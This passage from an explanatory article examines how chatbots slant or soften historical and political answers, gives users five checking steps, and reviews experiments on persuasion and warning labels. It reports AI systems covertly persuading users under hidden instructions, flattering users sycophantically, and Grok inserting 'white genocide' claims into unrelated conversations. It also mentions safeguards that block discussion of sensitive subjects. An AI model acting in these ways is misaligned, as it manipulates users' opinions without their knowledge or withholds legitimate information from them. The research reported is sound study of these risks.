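With neutral requests, the models almost never presented the revisionist account as true. Even Mistral, the worst of the five, did so in only about 1.3% of all answers (4.2% of the 31.6% that failed). Softening was more common and made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures. The researchers give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". A reader who doesn't already know about the genocide would have no reason to question that description. The failure rates also include some fairly good answers. About a quarter of Qwen's failures scored 4, which means they included the main facts.

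Among the kinds of text, social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches failed most often, while fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters failed least. Some of these failures come from the task itself, because a 280-character post has little room for detail and a debate request requires arguments for both sides.

The jump to more than 80% mainly shows that models follow instructions. The revisionist requests used phrases such as "Challenge the mainstream Western narrative", and writing a text on request is different from asserting it. A history teacher might want a sample of propaganda for a lesson. A model with perfect steerable pluralism would do very badly on this test. The danger is that someone publishes the text without disclosing the request.

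The study has other limits. The models were small or medium-sized, and stronger ones may behave differently. The judges often disagreed. One failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers, and another failed 28.2% of the same answers. Five people checked only 30 answers. No professional historians helped build the set, and the entry on Guinea's Cultural Revolution gives 1960 in its title and 1968 in its factual account. Answers about Guinea failed 38.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Germany. The models may know less about Guinea, but mistakes in the reference accounts could also contribute to the gap.

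### Five steps for checking an answer

A user can guard against several of the failures that researchers have measured:

1. Remove any assumed answer from the question, and leave out personal opinions. Asking for one side's version produced it most of the time in HistoricalMisinfo, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adjust to the politics of the person asking.
2. Split the question into its parts. When Cocu and colleagues demanded "Yes" or "No" on Romanian history, models sometimes gave both answers to the same statement.
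3. Ask who disputes each part, and on what evidence. This guards against softened accounts and false balance, which together made up most of the failures in HistoricalMisinfo. Naming a rival view also helps. In the study by Guey and colleagues, answers included an inventor 84–91% of the time when the question named that person.
4. Ask again in another relevant language, in a new conversation. Models named Popov far more often in Russian than in other languages.
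5. Open the cited pages and find out who owns the sites. In NewsGuard's audit of election questions, chatbots almost never identified a partisan site as partisan.

These studies measured the failures, but they did not test whether people who follow all five steps end up better informed.

### The steps applied to one question

HistoricalMisinfo includes the 1979 war between China and Vietnam. Asking "Did China win its 1979 war of self-defence against Vietnam?" takes for granted the Chinese government's description of the war as a "self-defensive counterattack". It would be better to ask, "What happened in the war between China and Vietnam in 1979, and what do historians dispute about it?"

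The original question has at least three parts. Who invaded is a matter of fact. Chinese troops crossed into Vietnam on 17 February 1979 and withdrew by mid-March. Whether this was self-defence depends partly on the earlier border clashes, for which each government blamed the other. It also depends on law. The UN Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and the response must be proportionate.

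Who won depends on what China wanted. Vietnam had invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's ally. If China's aim was to force Vietnam out of Cambodia, it failed, because Vietnamese troops stayed for another ten years. If the aim was to show that the Soviet Union would not fight for Vietnam, China has a better claim to have won.

The user should then ask what evidence supports each position. A reply that both countries claimed victory is accurate but of little use without their reasons. The answer should also include which figures are uncertain. Estimates of Chinese deaths, for instance, range from about 7,000 to 26,000.

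Chinese and Vietnamese are the obvious languages to try next. Someone who reads neither can use a separate translation tool, but may then miss a change in a loaded word such as "counterattack". Both countries also control their press. After they restored relations in 1991, Vietnamese state media said little about the war for many years, so a vague answer in Vietnamese could also result from politics. Comparing languages can show the user what to investigate, but to determine which answer is right, the user needs work by historians who were free to reach either conclusion.

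If the chatbot cites Xinhua, the page is good evidence of the Chinese government's position but weak evidence of who started the border clashes. Ownership can be harder to establish for other outlets. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) used Wikidata, a public database, to look for state-controlled outlets and found fewer than half of those that State Media Monitor lists. An outlet that such a database doesn't list as state-owned may still be state-owned.

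Users also have to read the page, because ownership is only a rough guide to its content. In *SWARM* (2026), people labelled 2,183 search results for queries about Russian propaganda narratives, and 18% of the results supported the narrative. The rate was about 20% for both news sites and government sites, 25% for blogs, and 3% for Wikipedia and international organisations.

Users also should not reject everything in a government's account. The revisionist account of China's war with Vietnam in HistoricalMisinfo mentions border provocations and Vietnam's actions in Cambodia. Both refer to real events, whether or not one accepts them as China's justification for the war.

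### Whether slanted answers change opinions

This effort is worthwhile only if slanted answers affect what people think. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with accurate history. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

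| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

The default summaries made a small difference of a tenth of a point, which was not statistically detectable among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The result shows that two accurate accounts can leave readers with different opinions. Because Wikipedia is not a perfectly neutral baseline, the comparison cannot establish which account is slanted.

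Deliberately slanted models had larger effects. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's spare funds among four services, discuss the plan with GPT-3.5, and revise it. Hidden instructions made some versions of the model liberal or conservative. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so these changes may not have lasted.

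Paid participants discuss whatever topic researchers choose, but ordinary users may rarely mention politics. So for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The researchers estimate that these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

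The covert version mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, so it had few chances to persuade anyone. Daniel Karell, senior author on the history experiment, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the experiment's effects are modest but could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear build-up, but most participants saw too few arguments for this to be a good test.

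The small effect is reassuring about a chatbot that inserts one opinion into unrelated conversations, but less so about slanted answers to political questions, because people who ask such questions encounter the slant every time. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured social media in one group and gave a balanced account in the other. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations afterwards and by 0.10 three weeks later.

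### Warnings and source labels

Noticing a slant may not be enough to resist it. In the budget experiment, 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and the model influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out some benefit from noticing. People who said they knew more about AI than most were influenced less in a few of the comparisons, but they may also have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that knowledge protects people.

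Experiments that teach or warn people give better evidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play a language model going through the stages of training. This made their odds of being persuaded by a chatbot 42% lower, which would lower a 50% chance to 37%. The study had only 274 participants, and the chatbots asked for money or recommended hotels, so the result may not apply to politics.

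Two larger studies did test political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that developers or users can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Among 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

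Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two disclosures among 1,500 British adults who talked to a persuasive chatbot:

| Disclosure | Change in opinion on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because 98–99% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Yet since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users this.

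Warning users about bias does not always work. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with a tool that suggested slanted ways to continue their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the positions in the suggestions, and The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. People may find it harder to resist an argument they have helped to write.

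Warnings can also make people resist good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct economic misconceptions. Telling people it was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28%, even though it was arguing for what most academic economists believe. A useful warning would help people tell good answers from bad ones, but these experiments mostly measured whether warnings made people harder to persuade.

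A slant from pretraining is a different problem because there may be no hidden instruction to disclose. A chatbot could instead label its sources, for example by marking Sputnik as a Russian state outlet. None of these experiments tested such labels in a chatbot's answers, so the evidence comes from other settings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that credibility warnings on disputed posts have modest effects, and that posts without a warning gain credibility when others have one. A chatbot that labelled Sputnik but missed a fake local newspaper could therefore make the newspaper look more reliable.

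Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid detailed labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed notes on how a news outlet used AI led readers to check sources more often. The notes also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred more detail.

### Why users need help from developers

The five steps take time and skills that many users lack. Few people can judge an answer in a second language, and translation tools only partly replace that ability. Comparing answers across languages is most needed by people who speak only a language in which one government publishes much of the text, but they are the least able to do it.

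A user also sees only one answer, while the researchers who found these slants compared hundreds or thousands. Someone who asks in English and gets an answer that leaves out Popov can't tell from it that an answer in Russian would probably have included him.

Even users who could check an answer may not want to. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. Of these, 54.6% chose to keep talking to the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best rather than because its advice was more useful. In other experiments that The Transmitter describes, people often called chatbots that echoed their views "objective" or "fair".

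Some evidence suggests that developers might be able to offer balanced answers without losing users' trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.5 for a balanced chatbot, 5.2 for one that agreed with the user and 4.6 for one that disagreed. The result is tentative because only 14 people talked to the chatbot that disagreed.

But asking developers to solve the problem gives them more power. A company that decides which historical questions are settled, which sources are reliable and which views deserve space can influence millions of readers. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Well-meant restrictions can also do harm. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* warns that safeguards against offensive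 content can stop models from discussing sensitive subjects, especially those that concern marginalised groups. Even labels give power to whoever assigns them. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines strongly affected how accurate people thought the headlines were.

This is a good reason to limit developers' discretion, but leaving the work to users would not remove that discretion. Developers would still choose the training data, the examples of good answers and the search system, and those choices affect every reply. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests offering several chatbot personas instead of one, though it notes that researchers have hardly studied whether this would reduce bias. Many users might choose the persona that agrees with them. If one company wrote all the personas, it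 would still decide which views were available.

Outside audits would limit that power more directly. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so auditors can send it the same questions regularly and look for changes. This would probably catch a sudden change like Grok's. A slant present since pretraining would not show up as a change, so auditors would also have to compare a model's answers across languages and with those of competing models.
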